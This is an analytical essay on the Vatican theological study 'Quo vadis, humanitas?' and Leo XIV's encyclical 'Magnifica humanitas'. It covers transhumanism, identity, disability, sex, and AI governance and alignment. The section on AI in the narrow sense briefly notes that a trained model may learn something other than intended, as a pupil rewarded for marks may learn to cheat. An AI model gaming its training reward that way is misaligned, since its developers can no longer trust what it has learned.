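"Quo vadis, humanitas?" also resembles Leo XIV's letter on Nicaea, *In unitate fidei*, which came out three days before the audience. The letter's Italian text in the Vatican's *Acta Apostolicae Sedis* (2025) calls divinisation, or sharing in God's life by grace, "true humanisation" (no. 7), and the Commission uses almost the same words as the title of its conclusion. A shared tradition is a more likely explanation than borrowing, because the Commission had already published the idea in 1981, in a text that "Quo vadis,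 humanitas?" quotes in no. 147.

### How much of the industrial revolution is left

The phrase "industrial revolution" appears once in the study, in the quotation about Leo XIV's name. The English text does not contain the words "wage", "trade union" or "unemployment", and the Commission cites neither *Rerum novarum* nor *Laborem exercens*. Work comes up mostly in passing, as in the remarks that fast trains let people take jobs farther from home (no. 32), that drugs can improve performance at work (no. 55), and that Jesus learned carpentry (no. 144).

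When the Commission does discuss earning a living, it mainly encourages readers to look beyond that goal. It regrets that many young people plan only for a profession, economic security or the satisfaction of certain needs (no. 103), and writes that a vocation is not simply "finding a job to earn a living" (no. 106). Leo XIII, by contrast, started from the fact that a poor man must work to stay alive. A translator who has lost most of her clients to software might agree that life is more than a job and still worry about how to pay the rent.

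The Commission comes closest to her problem in no. 164, where it warns that people who are "of no use" to the powerful may become "waste material". It does not say that AI could put workers in that position, or what employers and governments would owe them if it did. A footnote refers readers to the paragraphs on work in *Antiqua et nova*, which is a fair reason not to repeat them. Still, someone who came to the study because of the comparison in no. 4 would learn very little about labour from the other 163 paragraphs.

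### The plan of the study

Each of the four chapters has a leading idea (no. 8). Chapter I (nos. 21–62) is about development. Chapter II (nos. 63–105) presents life as a vocation, and Chapter III (nos. 106–127) is about identity, which the Commission says its earlier documents had not explicitly explored (no. 11). Chapter IV (nos. 128–158) is about what the Commission calls the "dramatic" condition of human life. "Dramatic" here means that nobody's identity is settled in advance, because people form it through free choices that can go wrong (no. 12).

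The Commission starts with development because every idea of development assumes an ideal that distinguishes progress from decline (no. 22). Suppose a drug let people manage on four hours' sleep. That is clearly progress if the ideal is output, but if the ideal includes rest and time with one's children, it depends on what people do with the extra hours and whether their employers claim them. The Commission therefore thinks we cannot judge a technology until we have said what human life is for.

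### Why a tool can change its user

Earlier Church documents called digital media an environment, and the Commission also explains how a tool becomes one (nos. 32–33). It argues that the relationship between people and their tools is circular. People build a motorway to travel faster. Once it exists, they take jobs in other towns, firms spread out, and families arrange their days around the commute. These changes can happen without anyone intending them, and they also affect people who do not drive, because the local shop may close when its customers can reach a supermarket.

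The Commission argues that the effect is greater with what it calls "intellectual technologies", such as social media and AI, which influence what and how people think. People also use them to present themselves and keep up friendships, so they affect people more intimately than a technology that changes their route to work.

This is a better argument than the claim that technology is not neutral, because it identifies a mechanism. But it also applies to older inventions such as writing, which changed how people remember, and clocks, which changed how people work, so it does not show that digital technology is different in kind. The Commission needs only the weaker claim that sorting good uses from bad ones is not enough. For example, a family could use its phones only for harmless messages and still stop talking at dinner.

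### Nature, other people, oneself and God

The Commission then examines how these changes affect four relationships, beginning with our relationship with nature (no. 34). It argues that people who live among artificial things stop treating nature's limits as a guide and ask only what is technically possible. If they also want the highest profit, they exploit the land without restraint. Its examples are forests cleared for intensive farming and areas polluted by mining for the materials in technological products, with much of the harm falling on poor countries. Few of the examples involve digital technology, and some are not modern, such as concrete, which is on the list of artificial materials but was already used by the Romans. This passage does not mention the electricity and water that data centres use, which is a much newer problem.

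In the section on relationships with other people, the Commission acknowledges that the internet has made it easier to take part in politics (no. 42) and helped to expose human rights violations (no. 44). It also complains of "contacts" without real bonds and of political groups that treat one another as enemies (no. 45). National Catholic Register's *International Theological Commission* attributes a warning about loneliness, manipulation, exploitation and violence on social platforms to the Commission, but the warning is a quotation from Francis's *Christus vivit*.

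"Quo vadis, humanitas?" adds its own explanation of why people seek so much approval online (no. 43). The Commission accepts that everyone needs recognition, but thinks that people who no longer take their identity from nature, shared customs or social roles have to invent one, which is weak until others confirm it. They must then compete for attention, if necessary "by shouting or by distorting reality". It believes this leads to conflicts over identity, and that nobody can understand the crisis of Western democracies without it.

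The psychological part is plausible, but the only work cited for it is by Erik Erikson, who died in 1994, before social media existed. A simpler explanation is that platforms give more visibility to posts that hold people's attention, so even someone with a secure sense of identity may learn to shout. Both explanations could be true, but the first suggests strengthening families and communities, while the second suggests changing how platforms rank posts. The claim about democracy needs much more evidence than the Commission offers, since voters may also be angry about prices, housing or corruption.

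The third relationship is with oneself. The Commission worries that people who leave calculation, reasoning and translation to machines will lose some mental agility, but it sees a greater danger in a narrower idea of knowledge (no. 46). Schools and universities might come to value only what AI can process and treat questions about God, ethics or the meaning of life as matters of taste. A footnote refers to "various recent studies by MIT" and names one, about people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. Such a study could provide evidence about the loss of mental agility, but not about which questions people across a whole culture will stop asking.

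The Commission is more persuasive about the body (no. 47). It welcomes earlier diagnosis and better treatment, then describes a paradox that many secular critics of cosmetic surgery would recognise. People who pursue a perfect appearance admire an ideal body and work hard to achieve it, but they dislike the body they have because it gets tired and old. They come to think of it as something they own and can remodel.

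The section on God warns that a "virtual God" could take the place of the living one, and *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God* (Mares, 2026) opens with this danger. The Commission's worry starts with ordinary behaviour (no. 48). The internet offers a "religious market" from which people choose whatever suits their feelings, without joining a community, and many trust a search engine where they might once have asked a priest or an elder. In extreme cases, they request virtual blessings and exorcisms.

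The Commission then reasons that people who get religious advice from machines may start to expect the meaning of life from them too (no. 49). It writes that digital religion presents itself as if it could make a God in its own image, a reversal of Genesis, where God makes human beings in his. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user already believes would be a good example, since Christians think God sometimes asks for things they would rather not do. The Commission gives no figures on how common such reliance is, so the passage is better read as a warning about a temptation than as a report of a trend.

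### AI in the narrow sense

The Commission discusses AI itself in six paragraphs (nos. 36–41), which it places under relationships with other people. It first describes systems that find correlations in enormous amounts of data and propose decisions by inferences that no human could calculate (no. 36). The Commission is right that companies and states cannot always control such systems, but its claim that the system manages its "development objectives" independently is misleading. Developers choose what to reward during training and can change it. The main difficulty is that a model may learn something other than what they meant to teach, as a pupil rewarded for high marks may learn to cheat.

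The Commission then divides AI into a narrow kind, already in wide use, and artificial general intelligence, or AGI (no. 37). It correctly places systems that generate their own training data and refine their own internal processes in the first group, but the label "narrow" fits them badly. A single model still cannot do everything an educated person can, but it can now translate a contract, write software and prove a theorem.

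The most practical passage is about automated decisions (no. 40). The Commission doubts the reliability of the data and criteria behind such decisions, and lists the areas where this matters most, including medical care, loans, insurance, criminal trials, early release from prison and military attacks. The footnote cites Leo XIV's message to the Rome conference of June 2025, but the examples of mortgages and reoffending closely follow Francis's message for the 2024 World Day of Peace and his speech to the G7. The Commission proposes no rule and does not say whether a bank, for example, should stop using such a system, explain its results or let a person hear appeals.

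No. 39 is broader in scope. In it, the Commission asks whether it is enough to think of a human being as a maker and user of technology, and fears a "hyperconnected" world in which human behaviour becomes material for people with power or commercial interests. The agency headline about "social control" came from the last sentence of No. 39.

### Quantum processors and the distance to AGI

The clearest technical mistake is in no. 38, where the Commission describes AGI as a future technology that could replace "all computational and operational aspects of human intelligence" through extremely high computing speeds, which quantum processors would make possible.

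The leading AI systems of late 2026 ran on conventional digital chips, mostly graphics processors and similar designs linked in large data centres, rather than on quantum processors. Developers train such a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, and then reward it for solving problems. Models have become more capable because companies used more chips and data and found better ways to train them. Speed alone would not have been enough, since computers in the 1940s could already calculate faster than people but could not hold a conversation.

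Quantum computers have a large advantage over ordinary ones on certain kinds of problem, such as factoring big numbers, and little or none on many others. They may one day be useful for AI, but nothing in how AI has developed suggests that AGI requires them.

The other doubtful claim is that AGI is "still far off" (no. 41). The Commission seems unsure of it, because in the next sentence it leaves open whether AGI is "a distant dream or an imminent innovation". Many experts would have accepted "far off" when the theologians began work in 2022. It was much harder to defend by the end of 2026, when AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

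Mathematics is only one part of human intellectual work, and progress in it is hard to turn into a date for AGI. But "far off" suggests more confidence than the Commission had grounds for.

Neither correction affects the Commission's theology. The Commission holds that human intelligence belongs to someone who has a body, grows up among other people and is open to God (no. 41), and that dignity is a gift that does not depend on ability. Neither belief relies on claims about processors or dates. An editor could delete the words about quantum computing from no. 38 without changing the rest of the study.

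The timing of AGI matters more for the practical side. In no. 38 the Commission describes a vicious circle in which people let their own abilities weaken, AI causes problems they can no longer handle, and they ask AI to solve those too. It notes that some present this as destiny, but its call for caution in no. 41 implies that people can still choose otherwise. Schools and governments could work out slowly which skills and decisions people should keep if AGI were fifty years away, but they need to decide now if it may arrive within a few years. The Commission gives them little specific guidance on how to decide.

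## The document's case against transhumanism and its own account of the human being

In *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, the International Theological Commission argues mainly against transhumanism and posthumanism. It thinks both respond wrongly to the fact that human life is limited and ends in death. In no. 13 it lists four possible responses. A person can treat the limited world as all there is, escape into an imaginary infinity, try to come to terms with limits, or live with the tension between the finite and the infinite and hope for fulfilment as a gift.

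The Commission favours the last of these. Its footnote credits the analysis to the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who thought that people despair when they lose hold of either the finite or the infinite. The document hardly discusses coming to terms with limits, although many contented atheists have done so. A woman of ninety who has enjoyed her life and doesn't expect another would probably dispute the Commission's claim that nobody can find fulfilment in a finite condition.

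The Commission says transhumanists want to redesign human beings until technology makes individuals immortal, and calls this "both naive and arrogant" (no. 14). Posthumanists, in the Commission's strict sense of the word, no longer put human beings at the centre, and it accuses them of escapism and "a radical devaluation of the human" (no. 15). The terms are confusing because transhumanists call a greatly enhanced person "posthuman" but usually don't hold the views the Commission calls posthumanist. The Commission concedes in a footnote that the two movements sometimes merge.

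The Commission also says that transhumanists take a "naively uncritical view" of progress, and its footnote cites a page of *Transhumanist Values* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005). On that page, Bostrom writes that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism" and warns that technology could widen inequality, weaken human relationships or even end intelligent life. The charge may fit other transhumanists, but this page is poor evidence for it.

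### The objections to transhumanism

The Commission sets out its main objections in nos. 57 to 61. The first is that transhumanists judge the human condition too harshly (no. 57). The Commission objects to rejecting "the nature of things and of oneself", especially the body, though not to fighting injustice. It also doubts that resentment is a good starting point for progress.

This objection assumes that anyone who wants to change part of human nature rejects it. Max More, who set out modern transhumanism in a 1990 essay, denies this. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he calls the body "a marvelous yet flawed piece of engineering" and says that critics confuse dissatisfaction with loathing. A woman can have laser surgery on her eyes without hating them. But More also writes that human nature has no "claim on our allegiance", and Bostrom calls it "a half-baked beginning". The Commission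 is right that this is a low opinion of human nature. The word "resentment" is harder to justify, since Bostrom, in arguing for longer lives, wonders what Beethoven and Goethe might have achieved with more time.

In no. 58 the Commission objects to an "individualistic and elitist perfectionism" that accepts people only if they improve. Here the Commission assumes that a standard for improving people will become a standard for valuing them. That can happen, for instance when an employer first offers staff a drug for concentration and later expects them to take it, but it doesn't have to. Parents, for example, want their child to learn to read but don't love her less before she can.

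More also objects to the word "perfection". In Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism*, he insists that the aim is continual improvement, not perfection or paradise. Bostrom thinks people should be free to stay as they are, but he adds that we may prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile. That preference is close to what the Commission fears.

The Commission contrasts this perfectionism with the philosopher Hans Jonas's principle that our actions must allow "authentically human life" to continue on Earth. Bostrom similarly calls global security the most basic requirement of the transhumanist project, because extinction would end everything else. But he wants to preserve intelligent life that began on Earth, whether or not it stays human.

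In no. 59, the Commission objects that transhumanism could divide humanity, with an enhanced class above a "primitive" one on its way to extinction. It asks who would decide which class people belong to, and whether wealth would determine this. It also points out that hospitals and schools exist because people share certain needs. People who never fell ill might see little reason to pay for hospitals.

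All this assumes that enhancements would stay scarce long enough to create separate classes. Bostrom wants everyone, ideally, to have the opportunity to become posthuman, partly for reasons of fairness and solidarity. He argues that wide access is a reason to move faster, other things being equal, because delay leaves people to suffer and die. The Commission draws nearly the opposite conclusion and complains that such dreams divert money and energy from people who are suffering now (no. 63). Past technologies support both sides. Mobile phones reached most poor countries within a few decades, while some gene therapies still cost more than a million dollars per patient. Bostrom's wish for wide access is not evidence of which pattern a life-extending treatment would follow.

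In no. 60 the Commission says that the two movements tend to dismiss religion as fatalism that slows research. This counts against transhumanism itself only if the hostility is part of the philosophy and not just the attitude of some followers. The Commission's claim gets a good deal of support from More, who contrasts reason and technology with faith and prayer, describes Christian transhumanists as very rare, and cites a 2005 pilot study in which religious people tended to reject transhumanist ideas. But he thinks some religious beliefs are compatible with transhumanism, and mentions Mormons, Buddhists and liberal Jews.

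Kevin Gallagher, writing in Commonweal, thinks the theologians have underestimated how religious these movements are. He describes people in Silicon Valley who await superintelligence, discipline their daily habits for its sake, and in a few cases fear that a future AI will punish those who didn't help bring it about. If he is right, transhumanism is a rival to Christianity as well as a criticism of it, though this doesn't show that transhumanism is false.

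Finally, the Commission compares both movements to Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious teachings in which salvation meant escape from the material world (no. 61). The comparison works only if treating the body as replaceable amounts to treating matter as something to escape. But according to More, most transhumanists are functionalists and hold that a mind must always have some physical medium, so they don't believe in a pure spirit that could leave matter behind.

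That is a good answer to the "Gnostic" label, but it doesn't resolve the main disagreement. The Commission holds that the body is essential to a person's identity (no. 134) and that the immortal soul makes matter into a living human body (no. 62). A functionalist would deny both claims, and calling that view Gnostic doesn't refute it.

### Braidotti and Haraway

These objections fit posthumanism much less well. A footnote lists two books by the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, but the Commission doesn't discuss her arguments. In *The Posthuman* (2013), Braidotti argued that European humanists claimed to speak for everyone while taking a healthy white man as their model, so that women and colonised peoples counted as less than fully human. She described people as bodily creatures who depend on one another, on animals and on the earth. The charge of individualistic perfectionism seems odd when applied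 to her, since she criticises individualism herself. If accused of devaluing the human, she could reply that the humanist ideal she was attacking had already done that to most people.

The Commission says that posthumanists emphasise the cyborg, a mixture of organism and machine, but it never cites Donna Haraway, whose 1985 "Cyborg Manifesto" made the figure famous in academic theory. Haraway used the cyborg ironically, to help feminists question fixed ideas of nature and gender. She wrote that people should enjoy blurring boundaries but also take responsibility for the ones they draw. She later declined to call herself a posthumanist, partly because advocates of technological enhancement had adopted the word.

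The Commission is indirectly linked to Haraway through Pope Francis. In no. 19 it adopts the phrase "situated anthropocentrism" from no. 67 of his 2023 exhortation *Laudate Deum*. The phrase means that human beings have a central value but can't live or understand themselves without other creatures. In the paragraph before no. 67, Francis calls the world a "contact zone" and cites a book by Haraway.

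The Commission and posthumanists still disagree about whether human beings have a unique place. The Commission says they do, and warns against treating pets almost as persons (no. 126). It also argues that people who belittle human nature do so in a distinctively human way (no. 125). A dog, for example, can't argue about whether dogs are special. This shows that people have unusual abilities, but a posthumanist can accept that and still deny that these abilities give people higher worth. The Commission can't easily base human worth on abilities, because it says elsewhere that dignity doesn't depend on them.

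### Vocation, and identity as gift and task

The Commission's own account begins with an argument about birth that readers can accept without religious faith. The Commission criticizes transhumanists, and posthumanists even more, for forgetting that every human being is first of all a child (no. 86). A baby receives life, food and a language before she can do anything to earn them, and this early dependence later enables her to act freely (no. 88).

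The Commission then interprets the gift as a call. This step does require faith, because it depends on the belief that God wanted each person to exist (no. 100). It follows that nobody is superfluous (no. 101). Everyone has a vocation in this sense, not just priests and nuns, and people answer it by using what they have received for the good of others. The Commission contrasts this with a "life project" that someone plans entirely alone (no. 103).

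The Commission wants societies to guarantee every family the social and economic conditions to welcome and raise children, instead of planning a superhuman who has left childhood behind (no. 89). Many transhumanists could agree to that and ask why a rich country can't also pay for research on ageing.

In Chapter III the Commission applies the same idea to identity. A person receives a body, a family and a culture, but nobody begins life fully formed, so people have to keep working out who they are at every age (no. 112). The Commission compares this to sewing a suit to fit instead of putting on a ready-made uniform (no. 116). It rejects both arbitrary self-invention and simple obedience to other people's expectations. A farmer's daughter who becomes a violinist, for example, isn't betraying what she received, though she has to start with the hands and ear she has. For Christians, being a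 child of God orders the rest of their identity (no. 115).

Disability is the hardest test of this account, and the Commission admits it is on "very delicate ground" (no. 118). It says that God doesn't directly will the disabilities people are born with. But it thinks that dependence and vulnerability belong to every human life, and that disability can be an opportunity for "good, wisdom and beauty". It also calls disability an inescapable part of a disabled person's identity.

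This is a strong reply to anyone who ranks lives by performance, but it is less helpful to a disabled person deciding about treatment. Some deaf people regard deafness as part of who they are and don't want a cure, while someone born with a painful condition may want above all to be rid of it. The Commission says the voice of disabled people challenges a throwaway culture, but it doesn't quote any of them. A transhumanist who supports individual choice would let each person decide, but would need to explain how society can keep that choice free once most people have chosen the cure.

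### The polar tensions

Chapter IV is about what the Commission, following Romano Guardini, calls polar tensions. These are pairs of opposites that a person has to hold together, since one side can't simply replace the other (no. 132). It discusses four:

- **Body and spirit:** a person is a unity of the two, so neither a purely material nor a purely spiritual description is enough (no. 134).
- **Man and woman:** each discovers something about himself or herself through the other (no. 136).
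- **Individual and community:** people are social by nature, but each has a value that the group may not override (no. 137).
- **Finite and infinite:** people live within limits and yet want more than any limited thing can give them (no. 138).

The Commission objects that transhumanists and posthumanists oversimplify these tensions (no. 128). Someone who hopes to live on as software, for example, has given up on the body. The Commission believes that sin already distorts all four tensions, so that difference turns into rivalry (nos. 140–142). Faith doesn't remove the tensions (no. 162), but the Commission thinks that each finds its full meaning in Christ. The tension between body and spirit does so in the resurrection of the dead (no. 153), and the one between individual and community does so in the shared life of the Church, above all in the Eucharist (nos. 155–156). The Commission presents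 Mary as the human being in whom the tensions reach a harmony that leaves every element intact (no. 163).

The scheme is useful for identifying theories that leave something out, but less useful for deciding how much weight each side should get. During an epidemic, for instance, it implies that a government should respect both personal freedom and the common good. That is true, but it doesn't determine how long a quarantine should last.

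### Sex and identity

The tension between man and woman is the most disputed of the four. The Commission says that accepting one's sexed body as a gift, and not as a prison or as "biological material to be modified", is one of today's greatest challenges (no. 117). It adds that being a man or a woman is not "a contingent variable" to shape according to one's own perception (no. 136). It also holds that resurrected bodies keep their sex (no. 154).

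A footnote quotes *Dignitas infinita*, the Vatican doctrinal department's 2024 declaration on human dignity, which holds that any sex-change intervention, "as a rule, risks threatening" a person's unique dignity. The declaration allows treatment for people with genital abnormalities.

Some commentaries are harsher than the passage itself. *Commissione teologica e transessualità* (2026), on the Italian Catholic site La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, concludes from it that transsexuality "disfigures the image of God", words that the Commission doesn't use. Patheos' *The Heresies of Today's Technology*, an approving Protestant commentary, says the transgender movement shares the transhumanist wish to go beyond the biological body. That comparison is weak, because most people who change sex want an ordinary human body of the other sex and don't want to live for ever or exceed human abilities.

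The fullest criticism dates from 2024 and concerns the declaration. Francis DeBernardo, who directs an American group for LGBTQ Catholics, said that it offered transgender and nonbinary people "not infinite, but limited human dignity" (New Ways Ministry's *Vatican Document on Human Dignity Fails LGBTQ+ People* (2024)). He praised its account of why everyone deserves respect but objected that it didn't apply that account to them. The Vatican's defenders can answer that someone may have infinite dignity and still make a wrong choice. That is consistent, but they would need to show that the choice is wrong.

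Catholic World Report's *Transparently bad faith* replies that the critics offer no true theological argument based on Scripture or doctrine. The critics included theologians, eight of whom responded in New Ways Ministry's *A Painful Lack of Understanding* (2024). In an earlier academic work, *Our New Galileo Affair*, Ford (2023) argues that the Church's handling of gender identity and sexual orientation repeats the institutional failings behind its treatment of Galileo. The comparison has limits, since telescopes could help settle a question about planets but can't show what moral meaning a body has. It is stronger as a warning that Church authorities can be confident and wrong.

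The Commission says that identity is partly a task, so a transgender Catholic could object that transition is part of hers. The Commission could reply with its warning that our ability to give ourselves an identity is "not infallible" and that people can be confused about who they are (no. 113). But families, doctors and theologians can be confused about someone else's identity too. The exception for genital abnormalities shows that accepting the body as given can't mean leaving it exactly as it is. A defender would say that such treatment assists the body's sex while transition opposes it. That distinction holds only if bodily sex has the "original and permanent meaning" that the Commission asserts (no. 136), which its critics dispute.

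### Divinisation and the reader without faith

The Commission agrees with transhumanists that people want to go beyond themselves and calls this desire part of human nature (no. 23). It recalls that Dante invented the verb *transumanar* for what happens to someone who enters God's company in Paradise (no. 24). In his history of the word "transhumanism", More also mentions Dante but sets this use aside as religious.

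Dante described something close to divinisation, or sharing in God's life. In an old Christian formula, God became what we are so that we might become what he is. The Commission calls divinisation "the exact opposite" of transhumanist self-deification (no. 161). It argues that people ultimately desire something infinite, which they can find only in God (no. 147). Even a life of ten thousand years would be finite. God also offers friendship, which depends on a love that people cannot manufacture.

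More, in *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, answers that meaning comes from continuous development and needs no fixed endpoint. The Commission thinks moving forward without a goal is a sign of resignation (no. 70). This dispute matters less to someone who only wants another twenty healthy years. She isn't seeking infinity through medicine, so the Commission's argument gives her no reason to refuse treatment.

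Bostrom worries that a posthuman might differ so much from the person who became one that the original person would no longer exist. He sees a similar problem with Christian heaven, where souls lose many of their bodily attributes and a sceptic might doubt that the same person arrives. The Commission holds that union with God doesn't absorb or diminish the human being (no. 147). Bostrom answers that gaining abilities is less of a threat to identity than losing them, as education shows. Both answers are reasonable, and a reader who accepts one has some reason to give the other a fair hearing.

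The Commission's concern for history's victims depends less on faith. In no. 97 it writes that progress "risks trampling over the corpses of the defeated", and that history can't reach human fulfilment without justice for those who suffered. A secular historian could accept the duty to remember them. But the Commission also hopes that the dead themselves will receive justice in eternal life (no. 98), which no government can provide. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox philosopher and forerunner of transhumanism, had a similar hope. According to More, he hoped that science would bring everyone who had ever died back to life.

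The Commission ends with today's poor, who it expects will face the greatest risks from new technology. It asks Christians to watch the effects as "humble sentinels" and respond generously (no. 164).

Gallagher observes that the Commission doesn't refute transhumanism in detail, because the primacy of the human person is so basic to Catholic theology that it hardly needs stating. The Commission also says it aims to proclaim the faith as well as assess technology (no. 17). The document gives readers without that faith good reasons to worry about inequality, pressure to conform and contempt for weakness, but much less reason to reject an enhancement that is safe, voluntary and available to everyone.

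### A memory implant

To see how far the Commission's criteria reach, suppose a company develops a brain implant that helps people form and recall memories.

A man with early Alzheimer's disease wants an implant so that he can go on recognising his family. The Commission welcomes advances in medicine (no. 47) and defines enhancement as improving abilities beyond the normal or average (no. 55). His implant would be treatment, and the text contains no argument against it. The boundary between treatment and enhancement is less clear for a healthy woman of eighty, because some forgetfulness is normal at her age. The Commission also blurs its definition by listing artificial fertilisation as a field of enhancement, though infertile couples usually want an ability that most people have.

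In the next case, a healthy law student wants the implant to pass her exams. This is enhancement, but the Commission doesn't forbid all enhancement. It asks for a balance between what is technically possible and what is "humanly sensible" (no. 55) and gives no rule for finding it. The Commission's remarks on rejecting oneself (no. 57) would help her consider whether she wants to learn more or can't bear to be ordinary. But if she wants to learn more, they don't settle whether she should get the implant.

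The criteria are firmer about how her implant would affect other people. If law firms hired only graduates with implants, they would be treating everyone else as superfluous, which the Commission condemns (no. 58). If only rich families could afford one, the Commission's warning about a divided humanity would apply (no. 59). Both objections concern how people use the implant, and fair rules on hiring and price could meet them.

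A soldier might want a version that erases memories, to forget a massacre he saw. The Commission is wary of the idea that science can free us from "the pain of memory" (no. 70). Like Leo XIV, it also distinguishes human memory from the data that a computer stores (nos. 67–68). Erasing that memory might also deprive the victims of a witness they need, which is a serious argument against complete erasure. But the Commission doesn't discuss trauma, and a device that reduced the terror while leaving the facts in place might help the soldier give evidence.

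The last customer is dying and wants the company to copy all his memories into a machine so that he can live on. The criteria are enough to settle this case, because the Commission believes a person is a unity of body and soul. The machine would hold information about him but would not be him. Nothing in the text forbids him from still leaving the copy to his grandchildren as a kind of diary.

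## "Magnifica humanitas", May 2026: the encyclical on AI

Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), gives a central place to the question of who should control new technology. The International Theological Commission had said much less about this than about what the technology might do to human beings. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records that he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*. The Vatican released it ten days later. According to The Pillar, commentators had expected AI to feature in his first major teaching document ever since he explained his choice of name.

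*Magnifica humanitas* has 245 paragraphs in five chapters. Leo reviews the history of social doctrine in the first chapter and its principles in the second. The third is about technology, power and AI, the fourth about truth, work (nos. 148–169) and freedom, and the fifth about war and peace. It was the first encyclical to appear without an official Latin text, after a change in Vatican rules allowed officials to draft such documents in other languages.

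### The presentation and Chris Olah's speech

Leo XIV attended the encyclical's presentation in the Vatican's Synod Hall and spoke at the end, although popes have usually left it to cardinals to present their encyclicals. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026), Cardinals Fernández and Czerny presented the text and Cardinal Parolin moderated. The theologians Anna Rowlands and Leocadie Lushombo also spoke. Leo said the Church has no technical answers and doesn't want to displace the experts, but that it brings "a wisdom concerning the human".

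The other speaker was Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Fortune (2026) called him "a curious speaker" for the occasion, since he is a billionaire and a self-declared atheist.

Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, began by saying that every leading AI company, including Anthropic, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, such as the need to make money, competition in research, geopolitics, pride and ambition. Good intentions do not remove these pressures, so he asked for informed critics outside the companies to tell them when they were failing.

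He then raised three questions on which he thought the world most needed to hear from the Church:

- **The global poor:** AI may displace human labour on a very large scale. A few wealthy countries do most of the development, and Olah said that no mechanism exists for sharing the gains with the rest of the world.
- **Human flourishing:** he asked what a good life would look like for people and families if AI models become widespread, and said that a laboratory could not answer this.
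- **The nature of AI models:** his team keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He said he did not know what this means.

On the last question, Olah left open something that the Vatican's own note on AI had firmly denied sixteen months earlier.

Olah's criticism of the industry deserves some weight because it counts against his own company, Anthropic. But Anthropic also had something to gain from his appearance beside the pope. Critics can only persuade companies, and if commercial pressure can override a company's good intentions, it can probably override outside advice too. A company that learns its chatbot harms some teenagers may still keep selling it if its competitors sell one too. This is a reason to pass laws, but Olah did not propose any, although he wanted governments, among others, to get involved.

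### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo XIV begins the encyclical with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a different kind of city. He develops this in nos. 7–10 by contrasting Babel with Nehemiah's rebuilding of Jerusalem.

In the Book of Genesis, people who share one language start to build a tower meant to reach heaven and make them famous. God confuses their language, and they give up. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court in the fifth century BC, returned to Jerusalem to repair its ruined walls. The Bible lists the people who rebuilt each stretch, among them priests, goldsmiths, perfume-makers and a man with his daughters. Several worked on the part nearest their homes.

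Both stories are about builders, so Leo is asking who takes part in the building and what it is for, not whether to live without technology. Czerny used the same image at the presentation when he called the future of AI "a building site".

The story of Jerusalem is less democratic than this summary suggests, because Nehemiah had the Persian king's permission, timber from the royal forest and the powers of a governor. This may help the comparison, since subsidiarity also requires a higher authority to support what families and small groups do for themselves. A bigger difficulty is that everyone in Jerusalem knew what a finished wall looked like. Some AI developers want to build AGI, others want better tools for doctors, and some of their critics want them to stop. People can hardly divide up the work until they roughly agree on what to build.

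Leo returns to the image at the end of Chapter Three, in a section called "Two cities and two loves". The title refers to Augustine, who wrote that love of self had made one city and love of God another, and used Babylon and Jerusalem as their symbols. Augustine also thought that the two cities would remain mixed until the end of history. On that view, Babel would not be any one company or country, and some of it would be found in the Church too.

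### Power in private hands

In no. 17, Leo XIV writes that AI challenges social doctrine from within. One way to understand this is to compare AI with a factory. Leo XIII could apply the Church's existing principles to factory owners. AI is also a new subject for those principles, but it affects how people apply them, because they use it to find information, form opinions and argue. Leo XIV describes social doctrine as a "shared discernment", which depends on people being able to do these things well. If a parish group asks a chatbot to explain the causes of unemployment, AI influences the discussion as well as supplying its topic.

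Leo XIV is also concerned about how much technological power private companies hold (nos. 5 and 95). Governments paid for the first nuclear weapons and space rockets and decided how to use them, whereas companies have developed the leading AI models. If thousands of schools and hospitals use a company's model, the company can affect millions of people by changing the model's instructions, even though those people did not elect its directors. Pius XI made a similar complaint in 1931 about the few people who controlled credit.

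Governments can tax AI companies, restrict their supply of chips or refuse to buy from them, but this power belongs mostly to large and rich countries. A small country that depends on a foreign company's model has much less influence over that company. Government control of the technology would not remove the problem, since officials could use the same systems to watch their citizens. John Paul II's warning that nationalisation can simply hand control to another small group applies here too.

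### Systems that developers cultivate

Leo XIV's description of the technology is more accurate than the Commission's. He writes that developers cultivate AI systems more than they build them (no. 98). Olah also said in his speech that models "are grown", and he credited the pope with observing that they remain partly mysterious even to the people who train them.

The comparison is a good one because the developers of a language model do not decide what each part is for, as an engineer designing a bridge does. They choose the model's general structure, the text it learns from and the behaviour they will reward, but they do not set its billions of numbers one by one. Olah's field exists because researchers have to study a finished model almost as biologists study an organism.

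A developer might use this to deny responsibility for behaviour that nobody designed, an excuse we do not usually accept from people who raise animals. A breeder who sells a dangerous dog did not design its temper, but he chose the parents, trained the dog and decided it was ready for a family with children. AI developers make similar decisions, and they can also test a model before they release it. If they understand it less well than an engineer understands a bridge, they have more reason to be cautious.

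Leo also holds that technology is never neutral (nos. 9 and 104). Czerny said at the presentation, in a remark the Dicastery quotes, that the direction of AI "is not written into the technology itself" but depends on our choices. The two claims can be reconciled if many of those choices come before anyone uses the system. Suppose a company trains a program to sort job applications using records of whom employers hired in the past. The program will tend to favour similar applicants, even if the manager who uses it doesn't intend this. It is therefore not neutral, although its bias comes from how the company trained it rather than from AI in general.

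Leo still calls AI a tool, in a section titled "A valuable tool that requires vigilance". Francis had left it unclear how AI could be a tool without being neutral. The idea of cultivation helps explain this, because a tool can carry its makers' preferences even when they did not intend it to.

### Alignment and the choice of values

AI researchers use the word "alignment" for the effort to make AI systems do what people intend and respect human values. Leo XIV argues in no. 107 that this is not enough if only a few people choose the values.

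To align a model, a company typically writes down how the model should behave, has people or other models judge its answers by that standard, and trains it to give more of the answers that score well. Somebody has to decide what the standard says, who judges the answers, and what to do when two values conflict. For example, a model might have to choose between respecting a teenager's privacy and alerting her parents to a danger. Families and cultures disagree about this, but a company may settle it for a hundred million users with one paragraph of instructions.

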